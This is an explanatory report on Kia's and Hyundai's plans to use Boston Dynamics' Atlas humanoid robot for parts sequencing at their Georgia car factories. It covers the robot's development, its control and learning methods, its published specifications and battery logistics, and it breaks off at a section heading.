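# Kia's plan to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robots at its Georgia factory

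## Kia, Hyundai Motor Group and their two Georgia car factories

The South Korean carmaker Kia (2026) announced on 9 April that it plans to start using Atlas, a humanoid robot from its sister company Boston Dynamics, at its car factory in West Point, Georgia, in the second half of 2029. Under current plans, Hyundai Motor Group's Metaplant, a factory near Savannah, Georgia, will get the robot first, in 2028.

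A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, with legs, a torso, two arms and hands, and is meant to work in places built for people.

### Who owns whom

Hyundai Motor Group includes the carmakers Hyundai Motor and Kia, the parts maker Hyundai Mobis, the logistics firm Hyundai Glovis and, since 2021, Boston Dynamics, a robotics company in Massachusetts. Kia has its own shareholders and chief executive. Hyundai Motor has considerable influence over Kia as its largest shareholder, but does not own a majority. It held 35.17% of Kia at the end of 2025, according to Kia's published figures. The Group's chairman, Euisun Chung, held 1.81%, and South Korea's National Pension Service held 7.25%.

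Hyundai Motor Group took control of Boston Dynamics on 21 June 2021, when it completed the purchase of 80% of the company from SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, in a deal that valued the robot maker at $1.1 billion (Hyundai Motor Group, 2021). SoftBank kept the other 20%, which the Group's shareholders set about buying in July 2026. Lee's *Hyundai Motor Completes Acquisition of Global Robotics Company 'Boston Dynamics'* lists four buyers in 2021, none of them Kia: Hyundai Motor (30%), Hyundai Mobis (20%), Hyundai Glovis (10%) and Chung (20%).

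Kia acquired an indirect stake in Boston Dynamics a year later. Park (2022), in *Hyundai Motor to launch investment affiliate in US for further growth*, described HMG Global, a new Delaware holding company to which Hyundai Motor and Hyundai Mobis would transfer their combined 50% of Boston Dynamics. Kia had no Boston Dynamics shares to transfer, so it paid 456.4 billion won (about $350 million) in cash, according to Asia Economy's *Hyundai Motor Group Establishes US Investment Corporation*. In return it was to get 30.5% of HMG Global, which amounted to about 15% of Boston Dynamics on the 2022 figures. Because Kia part-owns the company that makes Atlas and also plans to use the robot, its forecasts for Atlas are those of an interested party.

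### West Point and Ellabell

Kia's own factory, Kia AutoLand Georgia (KaGA), is in West Point, on Georgia's border with Alabama. According to the Georgia Governor's Office, it began mass production on 16 November 2009 and could build 340,000 cars a year when Kia was about to spend more than $200 million preparing it to build the EV9, the plant's first electric model. By June 2026 the plant had over 3,200 employees. *HMGMA and Kia America Celebrate Production of Kia Sportage Hybrid* (2026), a notice from the Savannah area's economic development authority (SEDA), lists the models it was building as the Telluride, the electric EV9 and EV6, and the petrol versions of the Sportage and Sorento.

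The Metaplant, formally Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America (HMGMA), is about 250 miles to the east, in Ellabell. The $7.6 billion factory began production in October 2024 with the Ioniq 5, an electric Hyundai, and added a larger electric model, the Ioniq 9, in 2025. The Group first planned to build 300,000 cars a year there and raised that to 500,000 in March 2025 (Jin, 2025, *Kia to produce hybrid cars at Hyundai's Georgia factory from next year*). The target is now 580,000, which the plant's manager expects to reach in 2028 (Van Brimmer, 2026, *At the Hyundai Metaplant, manufacturing grows to three models*). In June 2026 the plant was still running a single shift, with a second due in the autumn and round-the-clock work by 2028.

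Counts of the Metaplant's workforce differ. SEDA put it at nearly 2,000 in June 2026, while the state's compliance reports show more than 3,800 at the end of 2025. The larger number probably covers more of the site, since those reports track an incentive deal that also includes a battery factory there. Under that deal, Hyundai has promised Georgia 8,100 full-time jobs by 2031.

Kia's West Point plant and Hyundai's Metaplant are easy to confuse. Claims Journal's *Kia to Use Robots in US, Debut Software Car and Hybrid Truck* (2026) reported that Atlas would go to Kia's "Georgia facility" in 2029 and to Hyundai's "own factory in Georgia" in 2028. Both descriptions are right, but a hurried reader could take them for one plant with two dates. Both plants also build the Kia Sportage, with the hybrid made at the Metaplant since June 2026 and the petrol version at West Point. Kia's chief executive,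 Ho Sung Song, told reporters in 2025 that Kia cars would eventually make up 40% of the Metaplant's output.

So Atlas may well handle parts for Kia cars a year or more before it reaches Kia's own plant, depending on where in the Metaplant the robots go. The factory has two assembly lines. Van Brimmer explained that the Kia Sportage shares one with the Ioniq 5 and Ioniq 9, while the other makes only the Ioniq 5.

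### What robots already do at the Metaplant

Most car factories work in the same order. Presses stamp sheet metal into doors, roofs and floor panels. The weld shop joins the panels into a bare body, and the paint shop coats it. In final assembly (also called "general assembly"), people and machines fit everything else, from the battery and suspension to the carpets. Parts supply runs alongside all these steps and involves unloading the suppliers' trucks, sorting the parts and bringing each one to the place on the line that needs it.

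Carmakers began automating the early stages of production in the 1970s and 1980s, when they started replacing welders and lifters with robot arms, according to the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* (AJC) in its July report from the Metaplant, *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* (2026). Before that, a hundred-pound car door took two people to lift and more to fasten, and people made every weld by hand, however awkward the angle. The Metaplant takes automation further, with more than 1,000 robots that stamp, weld, paint, lift and inspect alongside some 1,700 employees as of May, according to AJC's *Can man and dog robot work together at Hyundai plant* (2026). Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, already works there, checking weld joints for defects.

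At the Metaplant, hundreds of low, self-driving sleds carry parts and car bodies around the floor and replace the usual conveyors on the assembly lines. This makes it easier to change what the factory builds. AJC reported that the Metaplant needed two weeks to fit the Sportage Hybrid into its lines, while West Point, with its fixed conveyors, needed about ten months to add electric cars. West Point is harder to rearrange, but these figures overstate the difference. Going from petrol to electric cars is a bigger change than adding a hybrid to a factory designed for several kinds of drive. The two weeks also cannot cover all the work, because the Sportage needed a second weld line with hundreds of robots, which was installed the previous December and started up in May.

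Most carmakers still rely on people for final assembly. Brent Stubbs, the Metaplant's chief administrative officer, told AJC that his assembly shop has over 300 robots and 500 people, and estimated that a typical shop might have 30 robots. The Metaplant's robots lift doors, bolt parts into place, and join the battery, drive system and suspension to the underside of the car. The trade press article *Hyundai reshapes vehicle production at Metaplant America* (Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, 2026) describes how this last step works: cameras find the exact position of the body, the machine lines up the heavy assembly with it, and the tools check that every bolt is present and tight.

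These jobs suit a fixed robot because the parts are rigid and the movement hardly varies. Once the camera has found the car body, the arm can fit each door with the same movement. A wiring harness is harder to automate because it arrives in a slightly different tangle each time and bends when pushed, and the person fitting it knows by touch whether the plug is fully in. Jerald Roach, who heads general assembly at the Metaplant, named hoses, wires, carpets and trim panels to AJC as soft parts that pose this problem. People also work seat belts into position and make sure that buttons snap in properly. "That sense of feel is very hard to teach automation," Roach said, and he does not expect the need for it to go away.

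Roach and Stubbs both speak for a company that has promised the state thousands of jobs, so they have a motive to stress what robots cannot do. But the physical reason they give is sound, and the staffing supports it, since the plant automated much of its assembly and still kept 500 people there. The division of work between robots and people may change. In a July statement, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) said it expects Atlas to move on to assembling components by 2030, provided the technology is proven. It did not say whether those components would be rigid or flexible.

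### Parts sequencing

The first job the Group has in mind for Atlas is parts sequencing, which means picking car parts and setting them out in the order the assembly line will need them.

For example, the next three cars on the Metaplant's mixed line might be an Ioniq 9, a Sportage and an Ioniq 5, each needing a different roof rack. Suppliers deliver the racks in boxes sorted by type, so someone reads the production order, takes one rack from each of three boxes and places them on a cart in the same sequence as the cars. The worker on the line then fits the next rack to the next car without having to choose. If two racks are swapped on the cart, two cars get the wrong part or the line has to wait.

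The Metaplant relies heavily on this method and on kitting, a similar method in which the parts for one car travel together as a set. Roach told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that the approach lets the plant build several models on one line, cuts the number of decisions that assembly workers have to make and keeps the space beside the line clear of stock. Somebody still has to choose the parts, but does so all day in a sorting area away from the line, often handling large or heavy ones.

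At the Metaplant, machines already unload trailers, and self-driving vehicles carry parts to the line. The picking in between is harder for a fixed arm because the parts and boxes vary so much. It looks like a sensible first job for a robot that can see and has usable hands. Many of the parts are rigid, a slow pick causes less disruption in a sorting area than on a moving line, and mistakes can be caught before they reach a car. Hyundai tried Atlas on roof racks in October 2025. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, the first assignment planned for 2028 is to unload and sort incoming parts, especially boxes of large or heavy components that people find difficult to handle. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) gave a similar reason in January, saying that Atlas would relieve its workers of physical strain and riskier tasks.

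### Why a human shape?

None of this shows that the robot needs legs. The obvious alternative is a wheeled base with one or two arms, which has several advantages for sorting parts on a flat floor. It has fewer joints to buy and repair, and it has room for a large battery low down, where its weight adds stability. It also stays upright if the power fails, whereas a two-legged robot has to keep its balance and could fall on someone. Dulianinov (2026) goes further in an opinion piece, *Humanoid robots won't be the future*, arguing that specialised machines will prevail in factories.

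Boston Dynamics itself sells a machine of this kind, a warehouse robot called Stretch. It is a wheeled box with a single arm that grips cartons of up to 23 kg with suction pads. Stretch could plausibly do some of the unloading that the Group intends for Atlas. Its suction pads would be of little use for lifting a roof rack out of its packaging and slotting it into a cart. That task favors a robot with hands, but the robot could still have wheels instead of legs.

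The main argument for a full human form is that one robot could do many different jobs. Engineers designed factory stations, shelves, steps and gangways for the human body, so a machine of about the same size and reach could in principle take over one station after another without anyone rebuilding them. Changing its task would require new training instead of new equipment. Steven Ferguson, who works on manufacturing and AI at Georgia Tech, told AJC that humanoid and doglike robots can move around and do several jobs, while a fixed robot stays at one station. Another argument is that a design suited to many jobs sells in larger numbers, which lowers its price.

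Whether Atlas's legs are worth their cost therefore depends largely on how many different jobs each robot does. The legs may pay for themselves if the robot moves between many tasks, including some in places that wheels cannot reach. If it only sorts parts, wheels would be a cheaper way to move it around. Kia is considering Atlas for 16 manufacturing processes, which shows that the Group is counting on the robot to do varied work.

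The Metaplant is an odd place to show that factory robots need legs, because its floors are smooth and hundreds of wheeled vehicles already cross them every day. However, assembly workers there stand on a slow-moving belt that travels along with the cars, which made some new employees dizzy, according to AJC. A robot that can step on and off the belt would have an advantage over one that has to roll, but sorting parts before they reach the assembly line doesn't require that ability.

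The case for humanoid robots is stronger at West Point than at the Metaplant. West Point's designers did not plan for as much automation, and its conveyors are hard to move, so a robot that fits where a person works would spare Kia some of the rebuilding that fixed robots require. Kia still expects to adapt the factory for Atlas. To prepare, it also plans to turn its American operations into what the Group calls a Software-Defined Factory, a plant whose machines and processes run on shared software and data.

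## How Atlas went from research robot to factory machine, 2013 to 2025

Atlas began as a disaster-response robot. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded the first version, which Boston Dynamics unveiled in July 2013. The agency wanted a machine that could open doors, climb ladders and close valves in places too dangerous for rescuers, such as the Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 disaster. This first version had hydraulic joints and drew its power through a cable. In the final of DARPA's contest in 2015, the team IHMC Robotics completed all eight tasks with its Atlas, from driving a vehicle to breaking through a concrete panel, in just over 50 minutes. It came second, six minutes behind a South Korean robot.

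Later versions ran on batteries. Boston Dynamics used them to study balance and fast movement, and released videos of the robot doing backflips (2017) and running a parkour course (2021). Customers could not buy one. Robotics 24/7's *Atlas Humanoid Robot Gets a Grip in New Videos From Boston Dynamics* describes the late hydraulic model as a research platform, 1.5 metres tall and weighing 89 kg.

Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas on 16 April 2024 and presented an all-electric successor the next day, as Demaitre (2024) reported in *Boston Dynamics debuts electric version of Atlas humanoid robot*. Electric motors are quieter and need no hydraulic fluid, which matters more in a factory than in a laboratory. The robot's purpose had also changed, and in *Electric New Era for Atlas* Boston Dynamics described the new version as its first look at a real product and named Hyundai as the first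 place to test it.

The first factory-style demonstration followed within months. In a new video that Oitzman (2024) covered on 30 October in *Atlas humanoid robot shows increasing competence in latest Boston Dynamics video*, Atlas took engine covers out of suppliers' containers and slotted them into a wheeled rack, a small-scale version of parts sequencing. The robot received a list of bin locations, and Boston Dynamics said that nobody steered it or scripted its movements. It could also respond when a cover failed to go in. The demonstration involved only one kind of part, in a setting that the company had arranged.

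Early in 2025, Zachary Jackowski, who runs the Atlas programme, explained why Boston Dynamics had picked parts sequencing for the robot. A full sequencing system would have to handle thousands of different parts, some of them heavy, and remove them from dark compartments, including some near the floor or at the top of a container. In *Getting Real with Humanoids*, Jackowski also said that a robot isn't valuable if it damages parts, often needs help or takes painstaking programming for every unusual case.

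On 3 April 2025, Boston Dynamics (2025) announced that its majority owner, Hyundai Motor Group, planned to buy "tens of thousands of robots" in the next few years. The figure covered Boston Dynamics' robots in general, including Spot, Stretch and Atlas, and the company gave no separate number for Atlas, its humanoid. Spot was already inspecting Group factories and Stretch was working for logistics and retail customers, while Atlas was still in development. The two companies' announcement included no price or firm delivery dates.

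Atlas first worked in a factory that October, when it practised sorting roof racks at the Metaplant in front of a crew from the American television programme *60 Minutes*. It worked without human help, according to The Robot Report. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas Evolution from Research Robot to Industrial Humanoid* calls the visit Atlas's "first deployment", though it was a trial.

Atlas could do backflips in 2017 but did not sort roof racks in a car plant until 2025. Better motors account for some of the progress, but the larger change was in how engineers get the robot to move.

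### Model-predictive control

A two-legged robot falls over if it pushes on the floor in slightly the wrong way. For years, Boston Dynamics dealt with this using model-predictive control (MPC). The model is a set of equations describing how forces move the robot's body. The controller uses it to predict the robot's motion over a short period under different possible forces, and searches for the forces that give the best result. The robot carries out the start of that plan, then the controller repeats the calculation with new sensor readings.

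In symbols, write x for the robot's state (its posture and speed) and u for the forces it applies. The model f predicts the next state from the current one:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

The controller then looks for the forces u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ that make this sum as small as possible:

ℓ(x₁, u₀) + ℓ(x₂, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ, uₙ₋₁)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows when the robot strays from its task, loses balance or strains its motors. The controller typically sends only u₀ to the motors before solving the problem again. This constant replanning lets it correct for errors. If a foot slips, the next plan starts from where the foot actually is.

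A simple model of the robot's physics leaves out things that matter, while a detailed one may take too long to compute while the robot is moving. For parkour and dancing, Boston Dynamics modeled Atlas as little more than a single mass with resistance to turning, but this wasn't enough for carrying things. Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* describes a later model that included every joint and the forces between the robot and the object in its hands. With it, the hydraulic Atlas could lean back slightly before lifting something heavy, instead of reacting after the weight had pulled it forward. It jumped while carrying a 7.5 kg plank and jogged over boxes with a 15.9 kg bar.

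MPC also needs a rough description of good movement. For parkour, engineers computed each jump or vault in advance and stored it as a template, which the controller adapted to what the depth camera detected. Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas* reports that if someone moved a box half a metre, Atlas could still find it and jump there, and that a template for a 40 cm platform also worked for one of 52 cm. But the robot stopped if the box was too far away, and the controller could not go straight from a fast jog into a backflip.

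This approach suits a parkour course with a dozen moves. A sorting area with thousands of parts would need far more templates, plus a physical description of each object the robot picks up. Some objects, such as a coil of rope or a cloth, are very hard to describe in equations.

### Reinforcement learning in simulation

With reinforcement learning, engineers do much of the work before the robot moves. They start with a neural network, called a policy, that turns sensor readings into joint commands. They let it control a simulated robot, give it points for doing what they want, and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, and they can fall over millions of times without damaging any hardware.

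A video that Boston Dynamics released on 18 May 2026 shows the new production version of Atlas squatting, lifting a mini-fridge and carrying it to an engineer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Boston Dynamics Unveils Humanoid Robot Video*. *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work*, by Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, describes how they taught Atlas to do this. They began with a simple animation of the movement and rewarded the policy for staying close to it and keeping the fridge steady in the grippers. Atlas then practised for millions of simulated hours while the software pushed and pulled at both the robot and the fridge.

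The software also kept changing the fridge's weight, the floor's grip and the motors' strength. This technique, domain randomization, is meant to deal with the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on a real machine. A policy that works on many slightly different simulated fridges is more likely to work on a real one. Rodriguez and his colleagues trained theirs on loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kg), and the real robot handled more than 100 pounds (45 kg), with loose objects shifting inside the fridge. The robot adapted to the weight using readings from its joints, because a camera cannot measure weight.

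*ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Boston Dynamics and its sister research organisation, the RAI Institute, compared this approach with Boston Dynamics' own MPC system on Atlas in simulation. The researchers trained one policy to copy a range of movements from motion-capture recordings, ordinary video and animation. The table shows how far the joints were from their target positions on average.

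| Movement | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2.7° | 3.2° |
| Jog | 6.7° | 4.4° |
| Cartwheel | 13.6° | 5.0° |
| Handstand with a turn | failed | 8.4° |
| Roll on all fours | failed | 4.9° |
| Dance | failed | 5.5° |

Model predictive control (MPC) was as good as the newer learned policy at walking, where each foot lands at a predictable moment. It struggled once contact with the ground became complicated because, unlike the learned policy, it needs a schedule of which hand or foot will touch down and when. Sleiman and colleagues left out movements such as the army crawl because the MPC system cannot handle contact through knees or forearms.

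Sleiman and colleagues also ran the method on the real Atlas, which crawled, did cartwheels and performed a short breakdance. Each movement needed its own policy and about ten hours of training on a single graphics chip. The robot worked without vision on a flat floor with good grip, and the researchers did not test whether a policy could perform movements outside its training set. The method lets Atlas perform difficult physical movements, but copying a cartwheel is a different problem from finding the right roof rack in a box and seating it properly in a cart.

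### Learning from demonstration

For jobs like that, Boston Dynamics turned to showing the robot what to do. In October 2024 it began working with the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), as the company announced in Boston Dynamics' *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Toyota competes with Hyundai, but its institute had experience with what it calls large behavior models. These are neural networks that learn from demonstrations of hundreds of tasks, in the hope that practice at one helps with the others. (Google DeepMind is another partner, and Boston Dynamics (2026) scheduled Atlas deployments there for 2026.)

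The two organisations described their first results on Atlas in August 2025, in Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing*. People collect demonstrations, clean up and label the data, train a network on all of it, and test the result to decide what data to collect next, then repeat the process.

The demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset showing the view from Atlas's head cameras, holds a controller in each hand, and has trackers on the chest and feet. Atlas's hands move the same distance as the operator's, and it steps or crouches when the operator does. Model predictive control (MPC) keeps the robot balanced, so the operator can concentrate on the task.

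During each demonstration, the system records camera images, joint positions and the operator's movement commands. Someone also labels the recording with an instruction in words. The network then learns to turn recent camera images, joint readings and the instruction into a short sequence of movements for the hands, grippers, feet, torso and neck. Roboticists call a network that turns images and words into movements a vision-language-action model, although the term usually refers to systems that contain a larger language model.

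The Atlas network has 450 million parameters, the numbers set by training. It predicts 48 movements at a time, which is 1.6 seconds at 30 per second. Atlas usually carries out the first 24 before the network predicts again from new images. Like MPC, the network plans ahead, acts on part of the plan and starts over, but it bases its predictions on what operators did in similar situations rather than on equations for the object it is handling.

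It would be simplest to train the network to give the average of what operators did, but this goes wrong when there are several good ways to do a task. If half the operators reach around a post on the left and half on the right, the average hand goes straight into the post. Boston Dynamics therefore uses a method called flow matching. In its common form, training takes a recorded run of movements A and a set of random numbers Z of the same size, and blends them:

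M = (1 − t)Z + tA

where t is a random value between 0 and 1. The network v sees the blend M, the value t and the observations O (the images, joint readings and instruction). Training adjusts it to make this error small:

‖v(M, t, O) − (A − Z)‖²

The network learns the direction from random numbers towards a movement that a person made. On the robot, it starts with random numbers and follows that direction in small steps until it has a usable movement. Different starting numbers can lead to a path left or right of the post, but rarely through the middle.

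Boston Dynamics demonstrated this with parts of its robot dog, Spot. Controlled by a single network, Atlas folded Spot's legs and put them on a shelf, pulled out a low bin and filled it with face plates, then moved the remaining parts from another bin into a cart. It stepped, squatted and widened its stance as it worked. A person gave it a new instruction for each of the three stages. The upper-body version of Atlas also tied rope, spread a tablecloth and handled a 22-pound car tyre. The company found that it could often run these skills at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of the demonstrations without much loss in performance.

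These are impressive things to see in an uncut video. But Boston Dynamics published no success rate for any of them, so it is hard to say how close Atlas was to the standard Jackowski had set.

### What pretraining adds

Toyota Research Institute said in the joint announcement that its models would need fewer demonstrations as they improved. In a car factory, teaching the robot could cost more than it saves if every new part takes hundreds of demonstrations.

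The institute had tested the idea a month earlier on a simpler machine than Atlas. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) used two robot arms fixed to a table. They first trained a network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, a broad stage called pretraining. The institute had recorded 545 of those hours itself, covering 532 tasks, and took the rest from public collections. The team then fine-tuned copies of the network, giving each one extra training on a single task.

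The network had much the same design as the one that later ran on Atlas. It received up to six camera images, the position and grip width of each hand, and a written instruction. It output the next 16 movements, also covering 1.6 seconds. Each movement consisted of 20 numbers, 10 per hand: three for position, six for orientation and one for the gripper opening. Training used an older method related to flow matching, in which the software added noise to a recorded movement and the network learned to estimate that noise. Training minimized ‖ε − ε_θ(O, A + ε, k)‖², where O is the network's input, A the recorded movement, ε the noise, ε_θ the network's estimate of it, and k the noise level.

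Barreiros and colleagues compared a fine-tuned network with the pretrained network on its own and with a network trained from scratch on only the one task. Each got 50 attempts per task and condition on the real robot, or 200 in simulation. The real trials ran in random order, and the people running them did not know which network was in control. Before each attempt, they used a transparent overlay on the camera picture to put every object back in the same place. In all, the team reported on 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Few robotics papers test this carefully, and the team warns that many results in the field may be little more than statistical noise.

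Across all tasks together, the pretrained networks, once fine-tuned, outperformed those trained from scratch and needed three to five times less data to reach the same performance. In simulation, they matched that performance with less than 30% of the demonstrations. In a real-world task, laying a breakfast tray, a network fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations (about 34 of 229) got further than one trained from scratch on all of them. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported the reduction in data as "up to 80 percent", which is equivalent to five times less.

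Two simpler tasks suggest that pretraining helps most when demonstrations of a new job are scarce. The team had only 49 demonstrations of putting a kiwi in the centre of the table, and fine-tuning a pretrained network raised success on the real robot from 44% to 82%. For turning a mug the right way up, it had 490 demonstrations, and success rose from 84% to 88%. Two tasks don't prove a rule, but the pattern makes sense, and demonstrations would be similarly scarce for a part that has just arrived at the factory.

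Without fine-tuning, the pretrained network was never clearly better than the single-task one in the real-world tests, and it was clearly worse in three of eight comparisons. It sometimes picked up the wrong object and did a different task from the one in the instruction. When a fine-tuned network had to turn a cup upside down in simulation, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts. The researchers linked such freezing to the recordings, some of which began with the operator doing nothing.

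### Teaching a robot to move a part from bin to rack

Suppose Atlas's task at the Metaplant is to take a new engine cover from a supplier's bin and slide it into a slot on a rack. The numbers below are made up, but the steps follow the published method.

An operator puts on the headset and does the job through the robot 200 times, taking about 20 seconds each time. Colleagues change the setup between runs, so that the cover lies at a different angle, the bin is nearly empty, or the free slot is at knee height. The demonstrations take a little over an hour in total, though resetting the scene takes longer.

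At 30 readings per second, each run gives 600 training examples. Each example pairs what the robot saw and sensed with what the operator did over the next 1.6 seconds, so the examples overlap. Two hundred runs provide about 120,000 of them. Before training, staff discard the clumsy runs, trim idle time at the start and attach an instruction such as "move the engine cover from the bin to the rack".

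The team then fine-tunes the pretrained network and tries it 50 times on the robot. Suppose it succeeds 38 times, and in most of the failures the cover catches on the edge of the slot. The team can address this without writing code. The operator records some new demonstrations that start with the cover already stuck, and in each one pulls it back, lines it up and pushes it in. The team then retrains the network on the larger set and repeats the test.

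If TRI's results carried over, pretraining would cut the 200 demonstrations to between 40 and 67. That is far from certain, because the institute measured the reduction on arms that neither walk nor balance. Testing could also take longer than teaching. With 38 successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. To be 95% confident that the robot fails less than once in a hundred attempts, the team would need about 300 successes in a row.

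### Unseen parts, contact forces and recovery

A sequencing robot will regularly have to handle new parts. Barreiros and colleagues tested networks on mugs and other objects they had not seen, added clutter, and moved the task to a different robot station. In simulation, they also changed the lighting, colours and camera positions. Performance dropped on most tasks, though networks that were pretrained and then fine-tuned generally handled the changes better than those trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore helps, but a robot may still need new demonstrations for a new part.

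Learning from videos of people could make those demonstrations easier to collect. *ATLAS* (2026), a November paper about a separate system with the same name as the robot, reports that a simulated humanoid succeeded in 87 of 90 attempts at three picking tasks after learning from one video of a person. On each task, the system came within one success of the best competing method, which had used 100 robot demonstrations. It also picked up objects and carried boxes on a real robot. If this also works for awkward car parts, a factory could teach many jobs without an operator in a headset, but lifting an object is much easier than fitting a part into a tight slot.

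Controlling force is harder. The 2025 Atlas network took in images and joint readings and produced positions for the hands and feet. The operator got tactile feedback through the controllers, but Boston Dynamics did not list touch sensors among the network's inputs. The company said it still had to work on using touch to control grip force. The final push on a plug or clip depends on this sense of touch. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that policies built on demonstrations are limited because they rely too heavily on cameras, make contact mostly with the fingers, and handle almost only light objects.

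Their work with the mini-fridge shows that reinforcement learning can get around part of this problem, since the robot used its arms and torso and adapted to a weight it could not see. But holding a fridge against the chest takes more strength and balance than fine touch, so learning to do it does not teach a policy to seat a connector.

A network that learns by copying skilled operators has few examples of mistakes to learn from. Once the robot drops a part, it may face a scene unlike anything in its training data, and its next movement may make things worse. The first versions of the Atlas network could not deal with a dropped part or a bin lid that fell shut. Boston Dynamics fixed this by recording examples of recovery and retraining the network, without changing the software. That is much quicker than programming each case by hand, but someone still has to discover what can go wrong and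 demonstrate how to recover, which is partly why data is collected at the Metaplant.

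## January 2026: the production Atlas and Hyundai's plan for 2028

On 5 January 2026, at CES, the annual technology fair in Las Vegas, Hyundai Motor Group presented the version of Atlas that it plans to use in its factories. It also gave dates for the robot's first jobs and announced a partnership between Boston Dynamics and the AI company Google DeepMind. Boston Dynamics said it would start building the new robot immediately at its Boston headquarters.

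### What the robots did in Las Vegas

At the launch of the production Atlas, Boston Dynamics demonstrated only the prototype, the electric Atlas it had introduced in 2024. The prototype got up from the floor, walked around the stage for several minutes and waved, while an engineer steered it remotely. According to WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026), it then swung its arms towards a blue production Atlas, which was a static model.

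The next day's demonstration at the Group's booth was more informative. The Investor (2026) reported that the prototype lifted roof mouldings one by one and placed them in slots on a rack. The task was again parts sequencing, and a trained network controlled the robot. Engineers stood nearby in teleoperation gear, ready to take over if it made a mistake, and Boston Dynamics used their corrections for further training. The robot's error rate can't be calculated from the demonstration without a count of how often they stepped in.

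| Occasion | Robot | What it did | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 4 January | Prototype | Sorted roof racks at the Metaplant in October 2025 | Autonomous |
| Stage, 5 January | Prototype | Stood up, walked, waved | An engineer, remotely |
| Stage, 5 January | Production version | Stood still | None (static model) |
| Booth, from 6 January | Prototype | Put roof mouldings into a rack | Autonomous, with engineers ready to take over |

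The Group also released a promotional film. Everything else, including the production version's abilities, the dates and the output figures, was an announcement.

Hyundai Motor Group said that people could teach Atlas most tasks in under a day, but for the booth demonstration, Boston Dynamics' engineers had spent several days training the robot to handle the mouldings, the one industrial task that The Investor described. Both statements may be true, since "most tasks" allows exceptions and a public demonstration needs extra preparation.

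### The specification

These figures come from Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), the sales sheet for the production Atlas. The company's Atlas product page repeats the main figures and doesn't contradict any of the others.

| Feature | Figure |
|---|---|
| Height and weight | 1.9 m, 90 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 56 |
| Reach | 2.3 m |
| Peak load | 50 kg |
| Sustained load | 30 kg |
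| Load in one hand | 20 kg |
| Battery life | 4 hours, or 2 hours with heavy lifting |
| Battery swap | 3 minutes |
| Charging time | 1.5 hours |
| Operating temperature | −20 to 40 °C |

The Group's release gives the temperature range as 20 to 40 °C, but the 20 is a misprint for −20. The Fahrenheit figures beside it (−4 to 104) match Boston Dynamics' range.

A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a joint can move. An arm needs at least six to put its hand anywhere within a given space at any angle, three for position and three for orientation. Extra ones let it reach the same spot in different postures, for instance with the elbow raised to clear the side of a bin. Atlas's 56 also include those in its legs, torso, neck and hands. In a webinar on the design, a Boston Dynamics engineer mentioned ten motors of one type and thirteen of another, which would leave 33 degrees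 of freedom, presumably mostly in the two four-fingered hands. Most of the joints can turn all the way round, so in principle Atlas could take a part from a bin in front of it and swivel to a rack behind it without moving its feet.

The 2.3-metre reach on the sales sheet could mean height above the floor or the distance between outstretched hands. If it means height, Atlas can reach about as far up as a tall person. Aya Durbin, the product director for Atlas, said in a June interview that Boston Dynamics sized the robot to take items from a top shelf without a stepladder and from the back of a pallet (Association for Advancing Automation, *Aya Durbin on What It Will Actually Take to Deploy Atlas*, 2026).

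A factory would plan around the sustained load of 30 kg, since Atlas can lift 50 kg only briefly. Durbin said that Boston Dynamics is aiming at containers of 50 to 60 pounds (23 to 27 kg), which workers are supposed to move with lifting equipment but often lift by hand. Atlas could carry these all day, but only with both hands. The 20 kg limit for one hand will matter more in assembly, where a robot might need to hold a part in place with one hand and fasten it with the other.

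The temperature range covers a cold loading dock and most of a Georgia summer. Atlas also has an IP67 rating, which means it is dustproof and survives brief immersion in water, so staff can wash it down. Being washable is of little use for sorting car parts, but Boston Dynamics also wants customers in food and drink manufacturing.

Atlas can work without a fence around it. According to Boston Dynamics, it stops when someone comes within a certain distance and waits for them to pass. Its output in a busy sorting area will depend partly on how often people walk by.

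The sales sheet doesn't give the figures a factory manager would most want, such as parts sorted per hour, error rates and the average time between breakdowns. The design wasn't final. One engineer in the webinar said the head was the fifth version Boston Dynamics had built for a humanoid, and expected a sixth and a seventh before the product shipped. Another said the team had to guess in 2026 which skills the software would have in 2028 and 2030, and design the hardware to suit them.

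### Battery swaps in an eight-hour shift

Atlas walks to a charging station and changes its own batteries. If it starts an eight-hour shift fully charged, it needs one swap, after four hours. With heavy lifting throughout, it needs three, after two, four and six hours. At three minutes per swap, one swap takes 0.6% of the shift and three take 9 minutes, or 1.9%, plus any walking time not included in the three minutes. At Durbin's more cautious figure of five minutes per swap, the totals would be 5 and 15 minutes. If the robot works into the next shift, it needs another swap at the changeover.

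A drained set of batteries recharges in an hour and a half, less than the shortest time a full set lasts, so one spare set per robot should be enough for round-the-clock work.

The engineers first considered a built-in battery with fast charging, but charging a whole fleet that way would have drawn too much power. They also considered Hyundai's long-term aim of using Atlas in general assembly, where the line keeps moving. Atlas carries two batteries so it can stay on while it changes one.

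In a sorting area, a robot can get a few racks ahead before it leaves to swap its battery. At a station where a car arrives every minute, a three-minute absence would leave three cars without their part unless another robot or a person took over.

### Why sorting comes before assembly

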